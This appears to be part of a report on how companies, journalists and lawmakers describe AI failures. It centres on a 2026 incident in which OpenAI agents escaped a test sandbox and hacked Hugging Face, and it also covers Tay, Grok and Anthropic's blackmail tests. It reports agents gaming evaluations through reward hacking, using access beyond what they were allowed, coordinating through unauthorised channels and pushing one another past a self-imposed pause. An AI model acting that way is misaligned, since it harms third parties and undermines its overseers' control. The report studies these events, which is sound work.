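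Quinnipiac's repeated question is much better evidence, but it is about daily life. Stories about rogue agents could make people more afraid of losing control of AI without changing what they expect from it at home or at work. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll, is a reason not to rule out a rise. But that rise could have begun in the spring or earlier, as Quinnipiac's did. YouGov also surveys people who chose to join its panel, a method that Roser excluded from the comparison because it can give biased results.

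When Quinnipiac asked Americans after the summer's headlines which concerned them more, 52% still chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. That is roughly what one would expect, since earlier news stories were far more often about misuse than extinction.

Party differences fit the coverage less well. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, even though right-wing outlets had written more about extinction. If people took their fears from outlets on their own side, Republicans should have been more worried. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, the party gap on a similar question was five points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Donald Trump had opposed slowing down AI because of competition with China.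 Some Republicans may have been following him rather than the news, though right-wing coverage could also have changed since 2024.

### Other reasons to worry

Even if fear of losing control of AI did rise after July, the word "rogue" wouldn't be the obvious cause, because it arrived with news of a real attack. Someone who read only the plain Axios headline about a breach also learned that an AI company's models had broken into another business, which is a good reason to worry.

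Expert warnings increased at about the same time. Ortutay and Sanders write that even the leaders of companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. Readers might reasonably take those calls more seriously than the wording of a headline.

Fears about work had been growing for longer. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). Someone who expects to lose a job to AI may also answer more negatively on questions about AI that don't mention work.

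Americans were also using AI more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. The effect on their opinions is less clear. Frequent users in the metaphor study trusted AI more, but Americans overall liked AI less even as they used it more. This may be because enthusiasts choose to use AI often, while newer users include people whose employers expect them to use it.

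Readers' fears could also shape the coverage. If editors know their readers are already afraid of AI, they have a commercial reason to put "rogue" in the headline. Use of the word and public fear would then rise together even if the word had no effect on readers.

### How to separate the word from the event

A survey that is under way when a story breaks can help separate the effect of the news from other influences. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 Americans for one of the surveys Roser compared, and finished on 19 July 2026, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack. If the interviews had continued for another week, researchers could have compared people who answered just before the announcement with people who answered just after. Job fears and personal use of AI hardly change in a few days, so a sudden jump in concern would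 probably be due to the news.

That comparison would still mix the effect of the attack with the effect of the words reporters used for it. To separate them, researchers would need to question the same people before and after an incident, since readers of different reports may have had different views to begin with, and record which reports they read. They could then check whether people who read "went rogue" changed their minds more than people who read "breach". Some doubt would remain because readers choose their newspapers.

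Other countries could provide a second comparison. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled. If pollsters asked people in several of these countries the same questions before and after an incident, researchers could see whether worry rose more where newspapers preferred the equivalent of "rogue".

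A daily count of AI stories would also help if coders recorded the seriousness of each event separately from the wording of the coverage. Researchers could then look for weeks when the wording didn't match the seriousness, such as when reporters called a minor fault a rebellion or described a serious break-in plainly.

The most direct test of whether the metaphor has spread would be to keep asking people to complete the phrase "AI is like". Cheng and colleagues suggest surveying the same people repeatedly and linking changes in their answers to events. If "rogue" had changed how people think about AI, more of them should start comparing it to a mutinous soldier or a disobedient employee. If they became more worried but still compared it to a tool or a search engine, the metaphor would be a less likely explanation for their worry.

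## How have AI companies explained their own failures?

Between 2016 and 2026, four companies variously blamed public failures of their AI systems on organised attackers, long conversations, old code and the models themselves. They usually admitted some fault of their own too, but seldom described it as the main cause.

| Company and event | Main cause it gave | What it conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Tay, 2016 | A "coordinated attack" by some users | It had overlooked this kind of attack |
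| Microsoft on Bing, 2023 | Long conversations and the user's tone | It had not foreseen how people would use the chatbot |
| Anthropic on its blackmail tests, June 2025 | The models' goals and the threat of replacement | The scenario was contrived |
| xAI on Grok, July 2025 | Outdated code and extremist posts by users | It had made the faulty update |
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Models "hyperfocused" on a test | It had reduced their safeguards |
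| OpenAI on Hugging Face, August 2026 | Four kinds of misalignment | It had not monitored the tests and had missed early signs |

### Attackers, tone and old code

In Microsoft's apology for Tay, head of research Peter Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He also admitted a "critical oversight" and took responsibility for not seeing the possibility in advance. Microsoft had marketed Tay as a teenager, but it explained the failure with the computer security terms "attack" and "vulnerability", as though someone had broken into a server.

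Reporters could draw on either half of Microsoft's apology. TechRadar put the company's mistake in its headline, *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*. Another reporter, in an article preserved in the AI Incident Database, wrote that Tay's views were "a result of nurture, not nature". Lee had written that AI systems feed off both good and bad interactions with people, so the reporter was restating Microsoft's own explanation through the childhood metaphor.

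When Bing's chatbot began threatening people in 2023, Microsoft wrote in a blog post about the first week that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it. Microsoft still described users as part of the cause, but because they talked too long, and it did not mention attackers. The post came out the day before Kevin Roose's column about Sydney, so the column cannot have prompted it, although other users had been publishing hostile replies for days.

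In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first wrote that Grok had been too eager to please, which sounded like a description of a weak character. Three days later xAI gave a much more technical explanation, saying that an update had made outdated code active for 16 hours and that this code had left Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X, Musk's social network. The company stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

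xAI's reference to outdated "code" is as close as any of these companies came to calling a failure a glitch. But that code included instructions that someone at xAI had written in ordinary English, telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reply as a human would. The word "code" was accurate, since the instructions were part of the software, but it made a choice about how the chatbot should talk sound like a technical fault.

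### The apologies attributed to Grok

xAI published its July explanation through Grok's own account on X. NBC News then ran the headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts" and credited statements in the article to Grok. In The Present Age's *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, the media critic Parker Molloy objected that a company had apologised, not a chatbot, and that nobody would report a fatal brake failure as an apology from a Toyota Camry. NBC's mistake was partly xAI's doing, because the company had chosen to speak through its product. Still, a reporter who knew that xAI had written the text could easily have named it.

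Six months later reporters made the opposite mistake. Grok had been producing sexualised images of women and girls, and Reuters asked xAI for comment. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) recounts that the press office sent its stock reply, "legacy media lies". The journalists also saw a post on Grok's account, addressed to "Dear Community", that expressed regret for "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Grok had generated the post after a user asked for a "heartfelt apology".

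Reuters included the post as a statement, and other outlets adapted its story. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, CNBC that it was fixing "lapses", and *The Guardian* that xAI said it was working to improve its systems. xAI had made no such statement, and Reuters later amended its story and headline. Ball admits that journalists at several outlets, including his own, mistook the post for the official statement they were expecting because it looked like one. The mistake was easier to make because xAI had used the same account for a real statement the previous July.

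The January error did more damage than a human-like verb normally does, as in "Grok apologizes", because reports that xAI was repairing its safeguards misinformed readers about the company's response to images of children.

A chatbot's account of its own failure can also draw attention away from better evidence. In July 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* told subscribers that ChatGPT had admitted to fuelling a man's delusions. The man's mother had asked it to "self-report what went wrong", and it had produced text that fit the request. Molloy points out that the same article quoted Miles Brundage, a former senior employee who had spent six years at OpenAI, as saying that companies were trading off work on the problem "against shipping new models".

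Lawyers have treated chatbots as witnesses too. In a copyright complaint against Google, the publishers Hachette and Cengage cited a reply in which Gemini "confirmed" that a novel was in its training data. Ball explains that a model normally has no access to that data after training, so it cannot check whether a book was included. When he asked about this, the publishers' law firm pointed to long passages that Gemini had reproduced word for word, which are much better evidence than Gemini's reply.

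### Anthropic's words for misbehaviour

Anthropic coined the term "agentic misalignment" in 2025 for the behaviour in its blackmail tests. Its researchers compared a model that behaves this way to a trusted employee who suddenly starts working against company policy, which is almost exactly the rogue metaphor used in newspapers.

"Reward hacking", an older and less dramatic term, means much the same as proxy gaming, which is scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere discussed it in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Later that year OpenAI published the example of a boat-racing program that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Dario Amodei worked on both before he co-founded Anthropic, which helps explain why the two companies share so much vocabulary. The term can mislead newspaper readers because reward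 hacking need not involve breaking into anything, although OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026.

In November 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that when a model learned to cheat on programming tests during training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In one test it tried to sabotage software for safety research in 12% of runs. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much but learned far less of the wider misbehaviour.

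OpenAI had found something similar and described it in terms of character. Its paper *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes the spread of bad behaviour to a "misaligned persona feature", a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers can measure and adjust. The word "persona" makes the pattern sound like a personality, but others can test the researchers' claim about it.

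In their research, both companies attribute the failures to training, which the companies do themselves. Someone who reads "agentic misalignment" or "misaligned persona" in a headline may not realize this.

### From "security incident" to "misaligned strategies"

OpenAI filed its announcement of 21 July 2026 under "Security" and called the attack on Hugging Face a "security incident", the term Hugging Face had used five days earlier. OpenAI's primary lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with what models can do. The announcement mentioned alignment only in a list of remedies near the end. Yet it also said that the models had looked for secret information to "cheat the evaluation", the central fact behind OpenAI's later diagnosis.

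Other writers used the word sooner. Fortune (2026) had "misalignment" in the web address of a 22 July report, and before the end of the month Platformer was writing about "misalignment problems with OpenAI's models". OpenAI was already familiar with the term. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, it had disclosed alignment problems with another model only the day before its announcement.

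By August its chief executive, Sam Altman, was using the word about other models. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath, whom Altman told that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Then, on 26 August, OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment behind the attack:

- reward hacking
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
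- unauthorised communication between agents
- agents adopting goals from one another

OpenAI also acknowledged "weaknesses" in how it had responded to early warnings. According to CyberScoop's summary, the company concluded that the failure was one of alignment as much as security.

OpenAI's September version, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, went further. The company wrote that it had initially understood the event "primarily as a security issue" because it involved the compromise of a whole platform, but it now attributed the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The new title also described OpenAI's models as misaligned and mentioned their effect on third parties, whereas the July title had presented OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners addressing an incident.

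### What changed OpenAI's account?

New evidence best explains the August version. In July OpenAI knew that the agents had got out through a previously unknown flaw in a supplier's software, but it had not yet worked out why they tried so hard. Its investigators later found that before the incident none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. This pattern suggests that agents with no legitimate way to finish a task looked for another way. OpenAI's planned remedy, rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken, follows from this explanation.

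The outside review probably influenced OpenAI's explanation too, though its effect is harder to isolate. On 29 July OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and that it would draw on their work in its own report. Both groups study misaligned AI, so OpenAI must have suspected by then that it had more than a security problem. A company that knows outsiders are about to publish its agents' messages has a strong reason to give an explanation consistent with those messages.

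Press and industry pressure affected how much OpenAI disclosed. On 24 July, while AI executives were demanding details, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the incident was "an important moment for AI safety" and promised a public technical report. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But newspapers don't seem to have dictated OpenAI's vocabulary, since the company didn't adopt their favourite word, "rogue".

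Pressure had a clearer effect in September. On the 4th, researchers published a report on thousands of messages that OpenAI's agents had left on a disused German wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. Its officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet, according to Reuters reporting in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. They may have had a chance to notice even earlier. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's own network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on the site on 21 June, and that the agents stopped editing the next day.

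OpenAI excused its silence by saying that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be reported in research publications, whereas a break-in went through the normal procedure for security incidents and became public at once. This is a plausible description of how a large company handles its reports. It also shows that a label can have practical consequences inside a company even if readers never notice it. The owners of the wiki got no notice when the problem was classed as misalignment, but might have got one if it had been classed as a security incident.

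The old label was also too narrow to cover the wiki. Leaving notes on a page that anyone can edit is not a break-in, and OpenAI had to invent the term "agent spam" for it. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists the other behaviour on the September page, from using exposed passwords to bypassing access controls. "Misalignment" was the obvious word for all of this. So the August diagnosis probably came from the evidence, with some help from the reviewers, and journalists deserve much of the credit for getting OpenAI to apply it publicly to the wiki.

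Calling its models "misaligned" was a less comfortable excuse for OpenAI than the one it had in July, a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. The word leads people to ask who was responsible for aligning the models. This weakens the suspicion that OpenAI was shifting blame from its security team to its models.

### Advertising, excuse or prediction?

Critics say that describing AI products in human terms advertises how powerful they are and shifts blame from the companies to their products. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, made both accusations about OpenAI's July announcement. In a comment that Straight Arrow quotes, she wrote that OpenAI could show off "frightening capability while playing the responsible adult who contained it".

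The announcement was about breaking into someone else's servers, but parts of it read like an advertisement. OpenAI credited its models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of how well such models sustain long attacks, and encouraged security teams to apply for access. Its president, Greg Brockman, also told reporters that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But almost none of this boasting likens the models to people, and a chart of hacking ability impresses customers without suggesting that the software has a mind.

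OpenAI's August publications give the critics mixed support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report was too corporate, contained almost none of the agents' own words and treated the problem as mostly mundane. The blog post for a wider audience was livelier, quoting an agent that exclaimed "Holy shit" when it found it had administrator privileges. A company that wanted to impress the public would be expected to include such a quote, but the agents' reasoning was also important evidence, and Mowshowitz wanted more of it.

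The charge that companies use human terms to shift blame is less well supported. If that were their main purpose, they would use such terms most when they had the most to answer for, but Microsoft and xAI did roughly the reverse. They gave Tay and Grok strong personalities to attract users, then attributed the failures to vulnerabilities, session lengths and code. Musk's remark about Grok's eagerness to please is an exception, but xAI's formal statement explicitly cleared the model of fault. Anthropic used its most human-like language about staged tests that had hurt nobody. In January 2026, reporters made Grok look like the responsible party without any prompting from xAI, whose press office had only insulted them.

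Talk of misalignment did not protect OpenAI from criticism in August either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the company's failure to act, using facts from OpenAI's own report.

Defenders of describing AI in human terms argue that doing so helps people predict what a model will do. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a theory in which an AI trained on success comes to "want" three things: to succeed at its current task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain generally useful abilities. The attack matches all three, and agents even gathered passwords for the group rather than for their own test. A reader told to expect a glitch would not have predicted any of this behavior.

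A theory gains little support when its defenders use it to explain an event that has already happened. Anthropic's November 2025 study is stronger evidence because it was published eight months before the attack. It connected cheating in training with worse behaviour.

Still, "reward hacking" can correctly predict what a system does even if the system has no mind. The prediction is that a system will repeat what earned it points, as the boat in the racing game did. Newport can accept that while rejecting the idea of a rogue agent. Comparing a system to an employee goes further and can mislead. During the attack, one agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, enthusiastically welcoming the "authorization". People also give in to pressure from colleagues, but most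 would first wonder whether the colleague had the authority to give the order.

Companies may well like a description because it flatters their products, but it may still be accurate. There is fairly good evidence for the accusation that companies use such descriptions as advertising, but only weak evidence that they use them to shift blame. There is a good case that narrow terms such as "reward hacking" help predict how AI systems will behave, and a weaker one for whole characters such as the treacherous employee.

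### Which way did the words travel?

Most of the terms that can be traced went from companies to the press. On 26 August OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and the next day Infosecurity Magazine ran the headline *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*. The metaphor favours OpenAI, because a warning shot misses and this incident did affect Hugging Face. In an earlier example, Roose's column on Sydney quoted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as saying that teasing the chatbot down a "hallucinatory path" took it further from reality. If that column helped to popularise "hallucination", Scott was partly responsible.

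In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had no way to stop a future superintelligent AI from "going rogue". It avoided the word in July 2026, but DW still attributed it to the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) and Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* also presented the press's word as OpenAI's explanation. A month later ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reported that Anthropic and Meta had also said their systems had "gone rogue".

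These headlines weaken one of the critics' arguments. Johannes Klingebiel, the media researcher who accused OpenAI of blaming its model, told Straight Arrow that journalists on deadline tend to repeat a company's framing, and named "going rogue" as the framing in this case. Journalists did repeat much of the announcement, but they added the word "rogue" themselves.

Clear cases of a company taking a metaphor from the press are rare, and the best candidate is "jailbreak". Vice and CNBC were using the word about ChatGPT by February 2023, and OpenAI used it in its GPT-4 technical report that March. The press coverage came before the report, but the report doesn't cite it as the source of the word. OpenAI's staff could have picked it up where the reporters did, from users who were sharing jailbreaks online.

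## How do lawmakers describe AI failures, and where do their words come from?

AI companies seem to have adopted few of the words newspapers use for AI failures, but Congress has adopted more. OpenAI described its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 without calling them "rogue". By September, senators from both parties were using the word in official letters, and one put it in the title of a hearing. Laws on the same subject mostly use other terms, such as "loss of control" and "incident".

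### From "security incident" to "rogue operation"

The week after OpenAI's announcement, Senator Maria Cantwell told a telecommunications hearing that one of the company's models "broke out of the sandbox". She also called the attack an "unprecedented security incident", according to a transcript from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). The second phrase combines two from OpenAI's announcement, but she added the escape metaphor.

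On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they describe models "escaping a testing environment and autonomously attacking" Hugging Face. They never call the models rogue, although a footnote cites a WIRED article headlined "OpenAI's Rogue AI Agent Hacked More Than Just Hugging Face".

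Ten days later, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent OpenAI a longer letter. They warned of serious consequences for national security if "a rogue AI model broke out" and hacked other firms "in defiance of human commands" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Ramirez signed both letters, which describe the same attack quite differently, so she may not have thought the difference mattered much.

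A separate letter with 22 signatures went to Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counted 51 signatures across the two letters, though some members may have signed both. Stanciuc also wrote that the companies' systems had "slipped their leashes", which makes the agents sound like dogs rather than mutineers.

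Casar wrote to OpenAI again on 2 September, after the company and its outside investigators had published their reports. Casar (2026) complained of "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices" and pointed out that OpenAI let its tests continue both times its systems flagged suspicious activity, on 27 June and 5 July. This time the letter did not use "rogue", perhaps because Casar had less need for a metaphor with so much detail available.

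The 9 September letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office uses "rogue" eight times, most often in the phrase "rogue operation". By then the public knew that hundreds of agents had worked together, and "operation" suits a group better than Casar's "rogue AI model" did. But it also sounds like a secret military mission, which implies a plan and a commander. The agents had divided up the work, but they also got in each other's way, and OpenAI wrote that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

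Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI on the same day. In the letter, he referred to "incidents of AI models going rogue" and asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Letter to OpenAI | Wording | Sources it draws on include |
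|---|---|---|
| Ogles and Ramirez, 31 July | "escaping a testing environment" | OpenAI, WIRED, Reuters |
| Casar, Matsui and 27 others, 10 August | "a rogue AI model broke out" | OpenAI, Hugging Face, Politico |
| Casar, 2 September | "outside its authorized boundary" | OpenAI, the outside investigators |
| Blumenthal, 9 September | "rogue operation" | The outside investigators, *The New York Times*, posts by researchers |
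| Hawley, 9 September | "AI models going rogue" | Warnings by AI researchers |

The choice of word did not follow party lines. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, both used "rogue", while Ogles and Ramirez, also from opposite parties, did not.

### Did Congress get the word from the press?

Lawmakers may have taken the word "rogue" from the press. DW's headline about a model that "went rogue" appeared on 22 July, before any of these letters. The word probably did not come from OpenAI, which did not use it in its July announcement or its August post. But researchers and film-makers had used it for years, so a congressional aide could have known it without reading any reports about Hugging Face.

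Casar's August letter contains the best evidence of a direct link. It says the agent spent more than four days "loose on the internet", and a footnote cites a Politico article headlined "OpenAI's rogue models roamed the internet for 4 days and staged a second attack". Whoever wrote the letter had almost certainly seen "rogue" in that headline. But the footnote supports the claim about the four days, and the letter itself uses "rogue" in a later passage that has no citation.

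Senator Blumenthal's staff could have picked up the word "rogue" from either the press or researchers. His office's press release, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), says in its headline that "new reporting" revealed how agents "went rogue", and it credits *The New York Times*. But the letter itself cites the newspaper only for the limits OpenAI had placed on the outside investigation. The other five footnotes cite the investigators' report, a website about the German wiki that the agents had taken over, an online forum and two posts on X, so the staff got much of their information directly from researchers.

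Hawley also drew on researchers' writing. Kapko reports that Hawley's letter cited the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had written on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That warning would worry a senator regardless of what newspapers called OpenAI's agents.

The letter from Ogles and Ramirez is the clearest evidence that people who read the word "rogue" did not necessarily repeat it. They cited the WIRED article, which used the word, but wrote about models that escaped instead.

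Counting uses of "rogue" on congressional websites would also overstate how often lawmakers say it. Office of Rep. Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reproduces a news story whose headline attributes the phrase "rogue agent hacks" to Representative Ted Lieu. In the CNBC interview the story describes, Lieu spoke of "unauthorized hacks of other companies". The press had reworded OpenAI's remarks in much the same way in July.

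At least one metaphor, "warning shot," probably reached Congress from OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research echoed the company's phrase when he told senators in September, "These are our warning shots." Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who had used the phrase to *Time*.

### Did "rogue" change what lawmakers asked for?

The letters offer rough evidence, because they show what lawmakers who used the word wanted to know. Casar's August letter contains 23 numbered questions, including when OpenAI noticed the attack, whether anybody had warned the company, how it monitored the agents and what it had done to stop them cheating. Only a few concern what the agents were trying to achieve. The letter also raises OpenAI's "potential negligence" and calls for an investigation into its "culpability".

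The signatories asked a lot about the company, so the word "rogue" probably did not lead them to blame only the agents. It may still have encouraged them to simplify the story. The letter mostly describes one agent when there were hundreds, although it also asks the company to identify each model because public reporting had been unclear.

Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed a remedy that does match the metaphor. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu wanted the government to have clear authority to "shut down rogue AI models".

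In July, OpenAI could have stopped its tests if it had noticed the attack. A federal order to stop them would have helped only if officials had found out first. The bill's requirement to report incidents might therefore be more useful than the kill switch in its title, even though a kill switch sounds like the obvious answer to a machine that refuses to obey.

We can't fairly attribute the bill to the word, because a lawmaker who had read only the plain headlines could have had the same idea.

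### What they were already saying

Hawley was worried about control well before the attack. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (9 June 2026), he argued for federal action on jobs, data centres and safety. A year earlier, he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill covering "loss-of-control" scenarios. The summer's headlines gave both senators a vivid example of a danger they had already described, so the coverage cannot have caused their initial concern.

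News stories about chatbots have become part of the congressional record. In 2023 Stuart Russell cited Sydney's conversation with Kevin Roose to the Senate. In July 2025 Representative Andy Biggs, chairing a House Judiciary Committee hearing on AI and crime, submitted an article from the conservative outlet The Blaze. The hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025), gives the article's headline, according to which Grok 4 had brought humanity "several steps closer to the point of no return".

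Both examples show how a news story can reach lawmakers. Russell used the transcript as evidence of what a chatbot could do, while Biggs put a whole article into the record, including its metaphor of a countdown to superintelligence. Neither shows that a metaphor led to a law. A systematic search of hearings from 2016 to 2025 for mentions of Tay, the imaginary drone and Claude's blackmail test would show how often such stories reached lawmakers.

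### "If you break it, you pay for it"

On 30 September 2026 Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The title describes the agents as attackers and the country as their victim, and does not mention the companies. Two days earlier Sinha had complained of a "panic over rogue synthetic minds".

Hawley nevertheless spent much of the hearing blaming the companies. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," and reports his argument that people who make a product recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports a shorter version: "if you break it, you pay for it."

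Critics of the word "rogue" fear that it gives companies an excuse to deny responsibility for their AI products. Hawley used the word but shared the critics' complaint. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, the senator accused AI executives of announcing that "our product is out of control" and immediately adding that they were not responsible for it. Using the word therefore does not automatically lead to accepting the excuse.

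This example covers only one politician, Josh Hawley, who has long opposed big technology companies. He would probably have blamed OpenAI whatever the hearing was called. A lawmaker with no strong opinion might be easier to influence.

Other senators instead used the metaphor of a race with China. Rick Scott said the country had "to continue to be competitive", and Joni Ernst warned that if America paused, China would not. President Donald Trump, who also opposed heavy regulation, had met AI executives the day before and obtained a written safety commitment that he called "morally binding". Sinha notes that Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

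The race metaphor probably influences policy more than "rogue" does. It makes any rule that slows American companies seem to help a rival, which gives politicians who accept that AI is dangerous a reason not to act. Senator Gary Peters felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" for this reason. Ruben Gallego used the rogue metaphor to argue against the race metaphor, asking whether a government as controlling as China's would really let "AI rogue agents" go crazy.

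### Why the law asks who meant to do it

*AI Is Like…* (2023), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, reviews the role of metaphors in AI policy. It describes five stages at which they can matter: inventing a technology, studying its effects, setting the political agenda, drafting policy, and making decisions in legislatures and courts. It also lists 55 analogies for AI and some of their policy implications. Maas recommends that policymakers choose comparisons carefully and examine the assumptions behind each one, because an unexamined analogy can lead them to the wrong rules.

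The last of these stages matters most in a dispute over damage, because judges often decide new kinds of cases by comparing them with old ones. If an AI agent is like a product, product liability law applies. If it is like an employee, a judge may ask whether the employer should be liable. If it is like an independent criminal, the obvious defendant is the agent itself, which nobody can fine or imprison.

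The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that a person who knowingly used a software flaw to enter another company's computers would commit a crime under it. But the act was written for human hackers, and an AI agent is not a person. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked soon after the attack whether a company could be liable under the act when the "actor" (their quotation marks) is a program.

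At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said the difficulty was intent. Many criminal laws require proof of what the accused meant to do, and lawmakers wrote them with humans in mind. A company has no mind of its own, so its criminal liability, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". If nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, prosecutors would have trouble establishing the company's intent.

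Comparing the agent to an employee doesn't solve this, because a program with no legal duties cannot commit a legal wrong. Employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employee must first have committed one.

The rogue metaphor could even help a company's defence. An employer is generally responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, and in ordinary speech a rogue employee is one who has gone beyond it. Alston & Bird's definition is less helpful to the defence because it includes an agent that pursues "its assigned goal" by methods that exceed its authority. Such an agent is more like a courier who speeds to deliver a parcel on time, and courts usually hold the courier's employer responsible.

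Lawmakers can avoid questions about the agent's mind by choosing a legal standard based on the company's conduct or on the harm alone.

| Standard | What the accuser has to show | How it might apply to the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody meant to break in | Hard to prove, since there is no evidence that OpenAI wanted the attack |
| Recklessness | Somebody knew of a serious risk and ignored it | OpenAI continued its tests after alerts in June and July |
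| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | OpenAI had a monitoring system but did not run it on these tests |
| Strict liability | The company's system caused the harm | The agents broke in, however careful OpenAI had been |

Hawley's proposal is milder than his slogan, which sounds like strict liability because a customer who breaks a vase usually has to pay even if it was an accident. Roll Call describes a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

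The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) writes in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that Hawley prepared this bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with the Democrat Chris Murphy. It would amend the hacking law so that developers face civil and criminal penalties if they knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. OpenAI was testing how well its models hacked, so it could hardly deny knowing this, and the argument in court would be about whether its precautions were reasonable.

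Reports differed on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that they had. LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

Ohm recommended strict liability only when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and a platform for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure, so the incident that prompted the hearing might not meet this test. Ohm also suggested giving victims an explicit right under the hacking law to sue the developers of agents that attack them.

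Existing law may already be enough for some cases. Ohm mentioned state laws on negligence and defective products, and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Johnson (2026) concluded in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that current rules might not give a clear-cut answer. A court may soon have to provide one. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

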